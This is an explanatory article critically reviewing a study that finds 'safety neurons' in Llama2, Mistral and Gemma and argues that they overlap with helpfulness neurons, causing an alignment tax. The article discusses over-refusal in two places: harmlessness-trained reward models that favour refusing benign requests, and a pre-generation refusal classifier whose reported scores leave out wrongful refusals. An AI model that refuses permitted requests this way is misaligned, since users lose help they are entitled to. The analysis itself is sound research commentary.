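# Shared neurons for safety and helpfulness: the safety-neuron study by Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues and its account of the alignment tax

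## The alignment tax and how the study finds safety neurons

The alignment tax is the loss of usefulness that comes with training a language model to be safe. For example, a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also give less useful answers to ordinary ones. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation based on the model's individual units, or neurons. They looked for the neurons whose activity changes most during safety training, and they report that these are largely the same neurons that change most during training for helpfulness. On their account, the two goals need different activity from these shared neurons, so improving one worsens the other.

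Jianhui Chen and Xiaozhi Wang, who contributed equally, released the paper in June 2024 with Zijun Yao, Yushi Bai, Lei Hou and Juanzi Li. All six were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Wang, Hou, Li and others had published a related paper in 2022 on "skill neurons", whose activity predicts an input's label in a given task. A revised version of the safety paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, and its abstract keeps the central claims. The 2024 experiments cover three open models of nominally seven billion parameters each: Llama2-7b from Meta, Mistral-7b from the French company Mistral, and Gemma-7b from Google. According to a third-party summary on Papernotes, the conference version added a smaller fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, and its figures differ somewhat from those of 2024.

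### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Developers therefore train it further to be helpful and harmless. Helpfulness means doing what the user asks and doing it well. Harmlessness means not assisting with dangerous acts or producing abusive or misleading text. The two goals agree for most requests, such as one for a soup recipe. They conflict when a user asks how to open a lock without its key, because an explanation could help a burglar as well as a locked-out tenant, and refusing would also deny the tenant help.

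Researchers use "alignment tax" for two losses. One is a loss of skill, where alignment training makes a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm, such as translation or reading comprehension. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the phrase in this sense in 2022, when they found that their instruction-following models scored lower on public language benchmarks. The other is a trade-off between the two training goals, where a model becomes more harmless but less helpful, or the reverse. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described this trade-off in 2022, in the same work that produced the preference data for the Tsinghua experiments.

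Chen and colleagues use "alignment tax" to mean the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. They cite Amanda Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, who in 2021 used the term mainly for lost capability. The difference matters for reading the study's results, because a model can keep all its skills and still refuse more often. Chen and colleagues also describe the loss of helpfulness as inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their definition needs.

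### Neurons and the two stages of training

All three models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Given the vector $x$ for one token, the feed-forward block computes

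$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = \phi(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors that the model learned in training. A neuron, in this study, is one value of $i$. Its activation is the number $a_i$ at a given token, and $v_i$, its value vector, is what the neuron adds to the model's running state in proportion to that number. Llama2-7b has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 352,256 altogether.

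Chen and colleagues trained each of the three base models in two stages. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots, which taught the model to imitate the chatbot's replies. This produced the supervised model. The second stage was safety training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset. For this part, people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot and marked the more harmful of two replies, so the other reply counts as the preferred one. The training set has 42,537 such pairs.

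The method for the second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO). The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to imitate human preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it, which is costly and often unstable. DPO works on the pairs directly. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it minimizes

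$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of a frozen copy from before the stage began. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, governs how far the model may drift from the frozen copy.

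They left the model's original weights unchanged in both stages. Instead, they used (IA)³, a light fine-tuning method that learns one scaling factor per neuron and multiplies the neuron's activation by it. For Llama2-7b, the number of scaling factors is about 0.005% of the number of parameters that full fine-tuning would adjust. They chose this method so that they could compare the same neuron before and after safety training. If training changed the vectors $g_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$, neuron 500 in layer 20 might do a different job afterwards, and comparing its activations would mean little. (IA)³ keeps each neuron's value vector and changes only the strength of its contribution.

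The choice also limits what the experiment can find. Since the scaling factors act only on the feed-forward neurons, every difference between the supervised and the safety-trained model has to pass through those neurons, and copying all their activations across is guaranteed to restore the safe behaviour. The experiment can still test how few neurons are enough. Companies often train their models by adjusting all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how such full fine-tuning affects safety neurons.

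### The change score

To rank the neurons, Chen and colleagues let the supervised model answer 200 prompts from the harmlessness data. They then ran both models over the same text, prompt and answer together, and recorded every neuron's activation at the positions from which the model predicts the answer's tokens. This gave around 40,000 activations for each neuron. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the difference:

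$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_{i,t}^{\text{before}} - a_{i,t}^{\text{after}}\right)^2}$$

Here $T$ is the total number of answer tokens over all prompts, "before" stands for the supervised model and "after" for the safety-trained one.

Suppose an answer has four tokens, and a neuron's activations are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in the supervised model and 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in the safety-trained one. The differences are 0, −0.2, 0.2 and 0. The mean of their squares is 0.02, and the square root of that, about 0.14, is the neuron's score. The neuron's average activation is 0.2 in both models, so comparing averages would not reveal the change. A score of 0.14 is high for this study. In Llama2-7b, only 876 of the 341,248 neurons that Chen and colleagues counted scored above 0.1.

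The formula measures absolute change in activation, and (IA)³ multiplies activations by a scaling factor. A neuron whose activations are usually large can therefore get a high score from a small adjustment of its scaling factor, while a neuron with small activations needs a large adjustment.

Running both models over the supervised model's answer is a shortcut, since the safety-trained model would often have answered differently. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with the safety-trained model's answers, and with the raw model in the comparison, and the method worked about as well each time. The results were less stable when they recorded activations on the prompt instead of the answer.

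### Dynamic activation patching

A high change score shows only that a neuron behaves differently after safety training. Whether the difference makes the answers safer is a causal question, and the usual tool for such questions is activation patching: run a model, overwrite some of its activations with values from another run, and see whether the output changes. Earlier work mostly looked at the probability of a single next token. That is too little for safety, where the harm may lie in a whole paragraph. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the operation at every token:

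1. Run the safety-trained model on the text so far and store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the supervised model on the same text, replacing its activations for those neurons with the stored ones. All other neurons compute as usual.
3. Take the token that the patched model predicts and add it to the text.
4. Go back to the first step with the longer text, until the answer is complete.

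The patched model writes all the text, while the safety-trained model only supplies new activations for what has been written so far. The procedure therefore tests whether the chosen neurons are sufficient to carry the safe behaviour from one model to the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a method for making models safe, because it requires a safe model to copy from.

Chen and colleagues scored the finished answers with a cost model, a language model that other researchers had trained to rate how unsafe an answer is. Lower scores mean safer answers, and the study treats a score above zero as harmful. One model's answer suggesting pranks to play on a senile person, such as hiding their hearing aid, scored 23.4. Meta's own safety-trained chat version of Llama2-7b averages about −14 on BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety. On answers from the supervised Llama2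 model, the cost scores have a correlation of −0.77 with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings, where higher is better, so the two measures agree fairly well.

### What 20,000 neurons restore

Chen and colleagues patched more and more neurons into the supervised model, starting with those that had the highest change scores. The answers gradually became safer. They report that patching around 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, and they called these the safety neurons. The table gives the 2024 cost scores on BeaverTails. Its last column divides the improvement from patching by the improvement from safety training.

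| Model | 20,000 neurons as share of all | Supervised model | Patched model | Safety-trained model | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7b | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7b | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

For Llama2, the patched model is marginally safer than the model that supplied the activations. Gemma reaches 90% only if one divides the raw scores (12.6 by 13.6), which counts safety the supervised model already had as part of the patch's effect. The same calculation gives between 71% and 82% on two other tests, HarmBench (a list of harmful behaviours) and JailBreakLLMs (prompts that people wrote to get round chatbots' safeguards). The conference version uses this ratio as its official measure of causal effect, according to Papernotes, which lists 101% for Llama2, 90% for Mistral, 96% for Gemma and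 83% for Qwen2.5 on BeaverTails, and 68% to 79% on HarmBench. "Most of the gain" describes the results in both versions more accurately than "over 90%".

Patching barely affected general language ability. Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. In the 2024 results, perplexity stayed at 5.4 for Llama2 and rose by 0.1 for the other two models, no more than under full safety training. If the alignment tax is taken to mean lost skill, it looks small here, at least by this coarse measure. Perplexity does not measure the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

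The patch also worked on the raw models, which had gone through neither stage of training. Llama2's cost score fell from 2.2 to −7.2, well below that of the supervised model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are already present after the first training and that safety training uses them. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. It is much less clear what the neurons do. A value vector can be translated into the words it makes more likely. For the top safety neurons in Llama2, these words have no visible link to safety. One neuron promotes words related to food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets.

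As a control, Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 neurons chosen at random, with the same number in each layer as in the safety set. This had no effect on the cost scores, and the difference from the safety neurons was very unlikely to be due to chance (the largest p-value was about one in a million). When they moved down the ranking and patched blocks of 20,000 neurons with lower change scores, the effect faded quickly. This is partly a result of the method, since a neuron with a low change score has nearly the same activation in both models, and overwriting it does almost nothing. The control does rule out the possibility that patching any large set of neurons from the safe model would have the same effect. It doesn't show whether the high-scoring neurons have a particular connection with safety or would change under any kind of preference training. Testing that requires training the same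 models towards other goals and comparing the neurons that change.

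## How far safety neurons and helpfulness neurons overlap

To test whether the high-scoring neurons are specifically connected with safety, Chen and colleagues also trained the models towards other goals and ranked the neurons again each time. They used seven preference datasets, of which two concern safety, two helpfulness, two reasoning, and one information extraction (picking out facts such as names and events from a text). The last column of the table gives the approximate number of times each training run updated the model, calculated from the stated settings of three passes through the data in batches of 120 pairs.

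| Dataset | Goal | Training pairs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Safety | 42,537 | 1,060 |
| RewardBench-Safety | Safety | 740 | 19 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Helpfulness | 43,835 | 1,100 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Helpfulness | 348,718 | 8,700 |
| RewardBench-Reasoning | Reasoning | 984 | 25 |
| H4 Stack Exchange Preferences | Reasoning | 18,726 | 470 |
| IEFeedback | Information extraction | 6,756 | 170 |

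For the helpful part of HH-RLHF, people asked a chatbot for help or advice and chose the more helpful of two replies. Stanford Human Preferences contains collective judgements of answers in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. The Stack Exchange set contains questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Chen and colleagues classify it as a reasoning dataset, but a good answer to a programmer's question is presumably also helpful, so the reasoning and helpfulness datasets overlap somewhat.

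### Comparing the rankings

Each training run gives every neuron a change score, and therefore a rank. To compare two runs, Chen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same in both, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ neurons without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s two ranks,

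$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For example, five neurons might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for safety training. If they rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for helpfulness training, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 0.8. If they rank 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 for reasoning training, the sum is 22 and the correlation is −0.1.

In Llama2, the neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness correlate highly, and the rankings for reasoning and information extraction correlate much less with either. Mistral gives similar results. The introduction to the 2024 paper calls the neurons for other abilities such as reasoning "distinct", while the 2025 conference version calls them "less similar". The later wording is better because a lower correlation between two rankings does not mean that their top neurons are different.

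Gemma fits the pattern less well. Its results were anomalous after training on RewardBench-Safety, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the dataset being small for a model with so many neurons. This is plausible, since training had only about 19 updates to set 688,128 scaling factors, nearly twice as many as in Llama2, but they did not test it. RewardBench-Reasoning is almost as small, so if too little training can disturb a ranking, it may also have lowered one of the correlations that make reasoning look different. Chen and colleagues add that the anomaly does not affect their account of the alignment tax, because their later experiment on the shared neurons uses the two parts of HH-RLHF.

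A correlation also provides little information about the neurons that matter most to the argument. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether they correlated the rankings of all neurons or only those near the top. If they used all of Llama2's neurons, the correlation would mostly reflect the 94% that are not safety neurons. Counting the neurons in both top sets is therefore a more direct measure of overlap.

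### Fifteen thousand shared neurons

Chen and colleagues report around 15,000 shared neurons, without separate figures for the three models. They compared the model trained on the harmless part of HH-RLHF with the one trained on the helpful part. They do not say how many helpfulness neurons there are, but they found them by the same method as the 20,000 safety neurons, so 20,000 is the natural assumption. If that is right, about three quarters of the safety neurons are also helpfulness neurons.

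Two sets of this size would share some neurons even if someone had drawn both at random. Each neuron in one set has a chance of 20,000 in 352,256 of being in the other, so in Llama2 the expected number is

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 20{,}000}{352{,}256} \approx 1{,}140.$$

The reported overlap is about thirteen times what chance would give. In Mistral and Gemma, which have more neurons than Llama2, chance would give an overlap of about 870 and 580 respectively. The size of the helpfulness set is uncertain, but this makes little difference to the conclusion, because random choice would produce an overlap of 15,000 only if that set held three quarters of all the neurons in Llama2.

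Even so, 1,140 is too low a baseline, because the safety neurons do not lie evenly across the model. In Llama2 and Mistral most of them are in the deep layers, near the output. In Gemma they are mainly in the first and last layers. If the helpfulness neurons crowd into the same layers, the two sets will meet more often for that reason alone. The expected overlap is then a sum over layers,

$$\sum_{l} \frac{s_l\, h_l}{n_l},$$

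where $s_l$ and $h_l$ are the numbers of safety and helpfulness neurons in layer $l$, and $n_l$ is the number of all neurons there. Suppose that both sets lay entirely in the last eight of Llama2's 32 layers, spread evenly among them. Those layers have 88,064 neurons, and chance would give an overlap of about 4,540, four times the simple estimate.

This crowding cannot explain the whole overlap. If both sets were spread evenly over the layers they occupy, they would have to fit into fewer than two and a half layers to share 15,000 neurons by chance, and Chen and colleagues report that Llama2's safety neurons occupy many layers. They could have settled the matter by counting the overlap between random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They used such sets as a control for patching but don't report how much they overlap.

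The safety and helpfulness sets overlap by about 75%, well below the 95% overlap between safety sets from different random seeds. Training for helpfulness therefore picks out a partly different set of neurons, with around 5,000 in each set absent from the other. Comparing the safety set with the reasoning set would be most informative. If those two shared 12,000 neurons, the 15,000 shared by safety and helpfulness would look much less remarkable. However, Chen and colleagues report only correlations for reasoning.

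### Neurons that rank high for any goal

The layers are not the only thing that two sets can have in common by default. Because (IA)³ only rescales activations, the change score also favours neurons that are strongly active to begin with. The following approximation is not from the paper. Let $b_{i,t}$ be neuron $i$'s activation at token $t$ without any scaling, and let $s_i$ and $s_i'$ be its scaling factors before and after preference training. If one ignores the changes that reach the neuron from earlier layers, $b_{i,t}$ is the same in both models, and the change score becomes

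$$S_i \approx |s_i' - s_i| \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_{i,t}^2}.$$

The score is thus roughly the change in a neuron's scaling factor times its usual activation. Chen and colleagues report that a neuron needed a score of about 0.035 to be among the top 20,000. A neuron with a usual activation of 2 reaches this score if its scaling factor changes by 0.0175, while one with a usual activation of 0.1 needs a change of 0.35, twenty times as much.

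A neuron's usual activation depends on the model and the text, and hardly on the training goal, so it pushes the same neurons up every ranking. This effect is stronger when the usual activation varies more from neuron to neuron than the scaling factor does. If the two vary equally (on a logarithmic scale) and independently, two training goals that change the scaling factors in unrelated ways will still produce scores with a correlation of about 0.5. This is only an illustration, since Chen and colleagues do not publish the scaling factors. Comparing the scaling factors alone would be easy and would show how much of the overlap comes from training.

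Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), who used activations to find helpfulness and harmlessness neurons in reward models, also found that the two goals share many neurons. A different ranking method can suggest more separation. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found less overlap between safety and general usefulness in the feed-forward layers of Meta's chat version of Llama2-7b than in its attention layers.

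The best reply to the objection is the comparison with reasoning and information extraction. Chen and colleagues used the same scaling method and change score for all seven datasets. If the rankings depended only on neurons' usual activation, all seven should agree about equally well. Instead, the safety and helpfulness rankings agree more with each other than with the rankings for the other goals, so something besides usual activation must bring them closer.

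The prompts, rather than the training, could explain why the reasoning ranking differs. A neuron's usual activation depends on the text the model is reading, and programming questions activate different neurons from everyday conversation. Chen and colleagues write that they found the neurons for each goal by "the same method", which suggests that they took the prompts from each goal's own dataset. In that case, the reasoning ranking could differ even if training had changed the scaling factors in much the same way.

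Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the prompts matter. They kept the supervised and safety-trained models fixed and searched for safety neurons with prompts from safety, helpfulness and reasoning datasets. Patching the resulting sets of neurons had different effects on safety. Similar kinds of prompts led to sets with similar effects, and the neurons were most effective on safety-related prompts. Since the two models stayed the same, the differences must come from the prompts. Running all the trained models on the same prompts would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training, at least for the neurons those prompts activate.

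### Source and size of the datasets

Another weakness of the 15,000 count is that both datasets behind it come from HH-RLHF. Anthropic collected them in the same project, and both consist of open-ended conversations between people and a chatbot. Some of the neurons may have changed because of what the datasets have in common, such as the style of the preferred replies, rather than because safety and helpfulness need the same neurons.

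The wider comparison partly addresses this. RewardBench-Safety and Stanford Human Preferences come from other sources, and Chen and colleagues describe the correlations between safety and helpfulness neurons in Llama2 as high without excepting these two datasets. A common source also doesn't guarantee a high correlation, since RewardBench supplied a reasoning set as well as a safety set. But this evidence concerns only correlations, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many neurons are shared between any two datasets from different sources.

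The datasets also differ in size. The largest has 471 times as many pairs as the smallest, and the three largest are all safety or helpfulness sets. Changes to the model can stabilize over a long training run, but the result of only 19 or 25 updates may depend heavily on which pairs the model saw. This could lower the correlations for small datasets, whatever their goal. Dataset size probably does not explain the main pattern, though, because RewardBench-Safety is the smallest set and Chen and colleagues report no anomaly for it in Llama2 or Mistral. The Stack Exchange set has 18,726 pairs, yet its ranking still correlates less with those for safety and helpfulness. Training on equally large random samples from each dataset would have been a cleaner test.

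### What full fine-tuning might change

Unlike (IA)³, full fine-tuning can also change what a neuron responds to. For example, it could make a neuron active on dangerous requests and inactive on harmless ones, so that safety and helpfulness could share the neuron without interference. It could also store the two goals in different places, including the attention blocks. The overlap might therefore be larger or smaller than with (IA)³.

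Chen and colleagues leave this question open but take some reassurance from a 2024 study in which Andrew Lee and colleagues found that DPO leaves the parameters of many toxicity-related neurons largely unchanged and mainly suppresses their activations. Later work weakens that reassurance. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, examined four models and found that toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. If the effect of training is spread this widely, a list of the most-changed neurons may miss much of it.

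### Why overlap does not show conflict

Even if none of these objections held, and safety and helpfulness training did change the same 15,000 neurons, the two goals would not necessarily conflict. The change score squares each difference in activation, so it does not record whether the activation went up or down. If a neuron's activation is steady at 0.2 in the supervised model and safety training raises it to 0.3, its score is 0.1. Helpfulness training would produce the same score whether it raised the activation to 0.3 or lowered it to 0.1, but the goals would conflict over this neuron only in the second case.

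Training for safety and training for helpfulness may change a model in similar ways. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) represents each goal as a vector that can be added to a model, and compares the directions of the two vectors. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, was consistently positive but moderate. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was small, and became visible only when the researchers varied the strength of the two vectors in finer steps. Shared neurons could therefore equally explain why training for one goal sometimes helps with the other. To show a conflict, Chen and colleagues had to give the shared neurons of one model the activations they have in the other, and measure the effect on both safety and helpfulness.

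## What happens when the shared neurons' activations are swapped

For this test, Chen and colleagues used two versions of each model, one trained for safety and one for helpfulness, each on its own part of HH-RLHF. They used dynamic activation patching to replace the activations of the roughly 15,000 shared neurons in the safety-trained model with those from the helpfulness-trained one. They then repeated the experiment in the opposite direction.

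The questions came from BeaverTails. Wang and colleagues scored the answers for safety with the cost model and for helpfulness with a reward model, both from 2024 work by Josef Dai and colleagues. The table gives the change in each score.

| Model | Patched model | Source of activations | Change in cost (lower is safer) | Change in reward (higher is more helpful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Safety | Helpfulness | +9.7 | +9.3 |
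| Llama2-7b | Helpfulness | Safety | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7b | Safety | Helpfulness | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral-7b | Helpfulness | Safety | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7b | Safety | Helpfulness | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-7b | Helpfulness | Safety | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Helpfulness activations made every safety-trained model more helpful and less safe, and safety activations had the reverse effect on every helpfulness-trained model. Damage to the models cannot explain this, since a damaged model would be unlikely to write answers that score 9.3 points higher for helpfulness. However, Chen and colleagues give no margins of error and tested on only 200 questions per benchmark, so Mistral's loss of 1.1 points of reward may not be meaningful.

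### How much of the safety training the swap undoes

The changes in cost are easier to judge beside the scores from the earlier patching experiment, which also used BeaverTails. The last column below adds the changes to those scores, assuming the swap started from the same safety-trained models with the same scores.

| Model | Cost before safety training | Cost after safety training | Cost with helpfulness activations in the shared neurons |
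|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | −2.4 | −11.8 | −2.1 |
| Mistral-7b | −7.6 | −13.5 | −6.1 |
| Gemma-7b | −8.2 | −13.6 | −10.8 |

The swap cancelled the whole benefit of safety training in Llama2 and left Mistral somewhat less safe than it had been before that training. Gemma kept about half of the benefit even without the shared neurons' safety activations. These neurons are clearly important for safety in all three models.

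A similar calculation suggests that helpfulness training had made the models less safe. Safety activations lowered the cost score of the helpfulness-trained Llama2 by 12.9 points. Its starting score must therefore have been at least 1.1, compared with −2.4 for the supervised model, unless the activations made it safer than the safety-trained model, which scored −11.8. The same reasoning gives starting scores of at least −1.6 for Mistral and −5.3 for Gemma, again worse than the supervised models. This supports one half of the trade-off, at least for questions like those in BeaverTails.

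### From the swap to the alignment tax

Chen and colleagues use these results to explain the alignment tax. A neuron can have only one activation at a given token, so a shared neuron cannot take both the value that suits safety and the value that suits helpfulness. Training for one goal therefore makes the model worse at the other.

They express this with varying confidence. In the 2024 paper, they write in the results section that the experiment "demonstrates" that the tax arises in this way, but in the conclusion they call this a "possible interpretation". In the abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, they write that the finding "helps explain" the tax. The more cautious wording suits the evidence better.

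Changing the shared neurons' activations changed both the safety and helpfulness scores. The overlap alone could not show this influence, because two rankings can agree even if the neurons affect neither goal. But the direction of the changes was to be expected. The two models differ only in their scaling factors, so copying all the activations would turn the safety-trained model into the helpfulness-trained one, which is presumably more helpful and less safe. Copying the activations of 15,000 of the neurons that changed most should take it part of the way, whatever the reason for the difference between the models.

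Swapping the activations of 15,000 neurons together also doesn't show that any single neuron needs different activations for safety and helpfulness. For example, a model might have two shared neurons, A and B, that both change in both kinds of training, though A mainly affects safety and B mainly affects helpfulness. Swapping both activations would improve one score and worsen the other, as in the experiment. Yet a model with A's activation from safety training and B's from helpfulness training could be both safe and helpful. Chen and colleagues could look for such cases by swapping smaller groups of neurons. They could also separate the neurons that the two kinds of training push in opposite directions from those that they push the same way.

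Even if safety and helpfulness really do work best at different activations, they may not require changes in opposite directions. If a neuron starts at 0.2, helpfulness training might raise it to 0.3 and safety training to 0.5. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.3 could then make the model less safe and more helpful, although both benefit from some increase. In that case 0.4 might be a tolerable compromise, and the alignment tax would be smaller than the swap suggests.

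### Comparisons that would test the explanation

The 2024 paper does not report what happens when unshared neurons are patched, a comparison that is also needed to attribute the tax to shared neurons in particular. Patching the roughly 5,000 safety neurons outside the helpfulness set with activations from the helpfulness-trained model might lower safety and leave helpfulness unchanged, which would be good evidence for the explanation. If it produced the same trade-off as patching 5,000 shared neurons with similar change scores, sharing would not be what matters.

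This comparison matters even more if DPO works through all the feed-forward neurons, as Yang and colleagues found for toxicity, because neurons outside the shared set may then also contribute to the trade-off. Swapping 15,000 random neurons is less urgent, since random neurons had no effect on safety in the earlier control.

It would be more useful to patch the shared neurons of the safety-trained model with activations from the supervised model, which had neither kind of preference training. If this raised Llama2's reward by nearly 9.3 points, the gain would come mostly from removing the effects of safety training, and there would be little evidence that helpfulness needs special activations. If the gain were much smaller, the activations from helpfulness training would themselves matter.

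Chen and colleagues also compare two models that were each trained for only one goal. Developers usually want a single model to meet both, and training on both kinds of preference at once might produce activations that neither kind of training produces alone. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) includes models trained for both goals, but they are reward models, not chatbots.

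### Cost and reward on different scales

In Llama2, safety activations improved the helpfulness-trained model's cost score by 12.9 points and reduced its reward score by 3.5. These changes can't be compared directly because the two scores come from different scoring models. A loss of 3.5 points could be serious if most answers' rewards lie close together. Dividing each change by the original gap between the safety-trained and helpfulness-trained models on that score would make the effects comparable, but Chen and colleagues publish only the changes, not the gaps.

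One can still compare changes in the same score. In Llama2, patching in helpfulness activations raised the safety-trained model's helpfulness reward by 9.3 points, while patching in safety activations lowered the helpfulness-trained model's by only 3.5. If the first patch did not make the safety-trained model more helpful than the helpfulness-trained one, the two models were at least 9.3 points apart before patching. In that case, even with safety activations in all the shared neurons, the helpfulness-trained model remained at least 5.8 points more helpful than the unpatched safety-trained model. For Mistral, the corresponding figure is 6.2 points.

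In these two models, most of the advantage in helpfulness did not depend on the shared neurons having their helpfulness activations. Other neurons may have produced it, or the shared neurons may have worked differently in combination with them. Either way, it is too strong to say that helpfulness "requires" different activations. The pattern was different in Gemma, whose reward fell by 2.9 points when the activations were swapped in one direction and rose by only 2.1 when they were swapped in the other.

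Given these figures, a model could even be nearly as safe as the safety-trained one and considerably more helpful. The patched helpfulness-trained models might come close to that, but checking this would require their final cost scores, which can't be calculated from the changes alone.

### Helpfulness on a safety benchmark

The larger difficulty is that the reward on these questions can count an answer as helpful for doing what the user asked, even if the user asked for something dangerous. This can happen because many BeaverTails questions invite a harmful answer, and annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

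When a user asks for pranks to play on a senile person, a reward model for helpfulness may well prefer a list of pranks to a refusal, because the list does what the user wants. If safety activations turn the list into a refusal, both the reward and the cost score fall. This is a trade-off between the two scores, but a developer would hardly want to avoid it. The alignment tax matters when the model becomes less useful for acceptable requests.

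Tanwar and Atanasova likewise warn that a reward model trained for helpfulness may give higher scores to unsafe answers that satisfy a request. Their experiments also show that such a model can favour answers that only look helpful. On four adversarial tests, in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, their helpfulness-trained reward models gave the better of two answers the higher score only 21% to 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were small, and the reward model in the swap experiment may be better, but a higher reward does not always mean that an answer is more useful.

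The length of the answers could also matter. To save time, Chen and colleagues stopped each answer on the safety benchmarks after 128 tokens, which is enough for a refusal but would often cut off a detailed explanation. The reward model may have given such explanations lower scores for being incomplete. If so, the measured difference in helpfulness is too small.

A better test would use ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues could have taken these from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, which has 2,354 test examples, or from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers that they used elsewhere in the study. If helpfulness activations also improved the safety-trained model's answers to these requests, the case for the study's explanation of the alignment tax would be much stronger. If the reward rose only on BeaverTails, the swap would mainly have made the model comply with requests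 it had learned to refuse.

There is some reason to expect an effect on acceptable requests. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on the harmless part of HH-RLHF, the same data as in the safety training here, and tested them on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The models scored an answer above a refusal only about 6% of the time when answering was correct, but scored the refusal higher 99% of the time when refusing was correct. The data may thus teach a general preference for refusing. A chatbot trained on it with DPO might not behave like a small reward model, but the possibility is serious enough to measure directly.

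The choice of prompts also affects the argument about conflicting activations. A neuron can respond differently to dangerous and harmless requests, so its safety and helpfulness activations conflict only on the same prompt, and on a clearly dangerous prompt the choice between them is easy. The swap shows that the activations lead to different behaviour on BeaverTails, but it does not show whether a model has to keep its safety activations when it answers harmless requests.

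### Refusing before the answer is written

Chen and colleagues tested a practical application that also provides some evidence on how the neurons behave with different prompts. They trained a classifier to predict from the safety neurons' activations whether a model is about to write a harmful answer. If the classifier predicts harm, the system refuses before writing anything. Llama Guard, an earlier safety filter from Meta, instead checks an answer after the model has written it.

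The classifier is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt. It adds them up with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability. To label the training prompts, Chen and colleagues let the model answer and counted every answer with a cost above zero as harmful. Because the label depends on the model's answer, a dangerous question that the model handles well counts as safe, which is sensible for limiting unnecessary refusals.

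Trained on BeaverTails and using 1,500 safety neurons, the classifier averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other benchmarks in the 2024 experiments. Adding more neurons improved accuracy little, and even 150 gave fairly good results. On average, safety neurons worked better than random neurons from the same layers, especially when the classifier used only a few. They also outperformed random neurons from the last layer and a baseline that always predicted the more common label.

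The safety neurons' activations therefore differ between prompts that lead to harmful answers and prompts that lead to safe ones, even before the model begins its answer. This makes it more plausible that a model could treat dangerous and ordinary requests differently while using the same neurons for both. It does not prove this, because a classifier can detect information that the model does not use.

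Chen and colleagues trained the refusal system's classifier on the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They report that the system made answers safer on average, including those of models that had already had safety training. But they averaged the cost only over the questions that the system accepted, which leaves out every refusal, including refusals of questions the model would have answered well.

A good classifier and a much worse one can produce the same average cost score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions safely, with a cost score of −10 each, and 20 harmfully, with a score of +10 each, for an average of −6. A classifier with 80% accuracy might stop 16 of the harmful answers and 16 of the safe ones, leaving 64 safe and 4 harmful answers with an average of about −8.8. A much worse classifier could stop 18 harmful answers and 48 safe ones, leaving 32 safe and 2 harmful. The average would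 again be about −8.8, although the user gets half as many safe answers.

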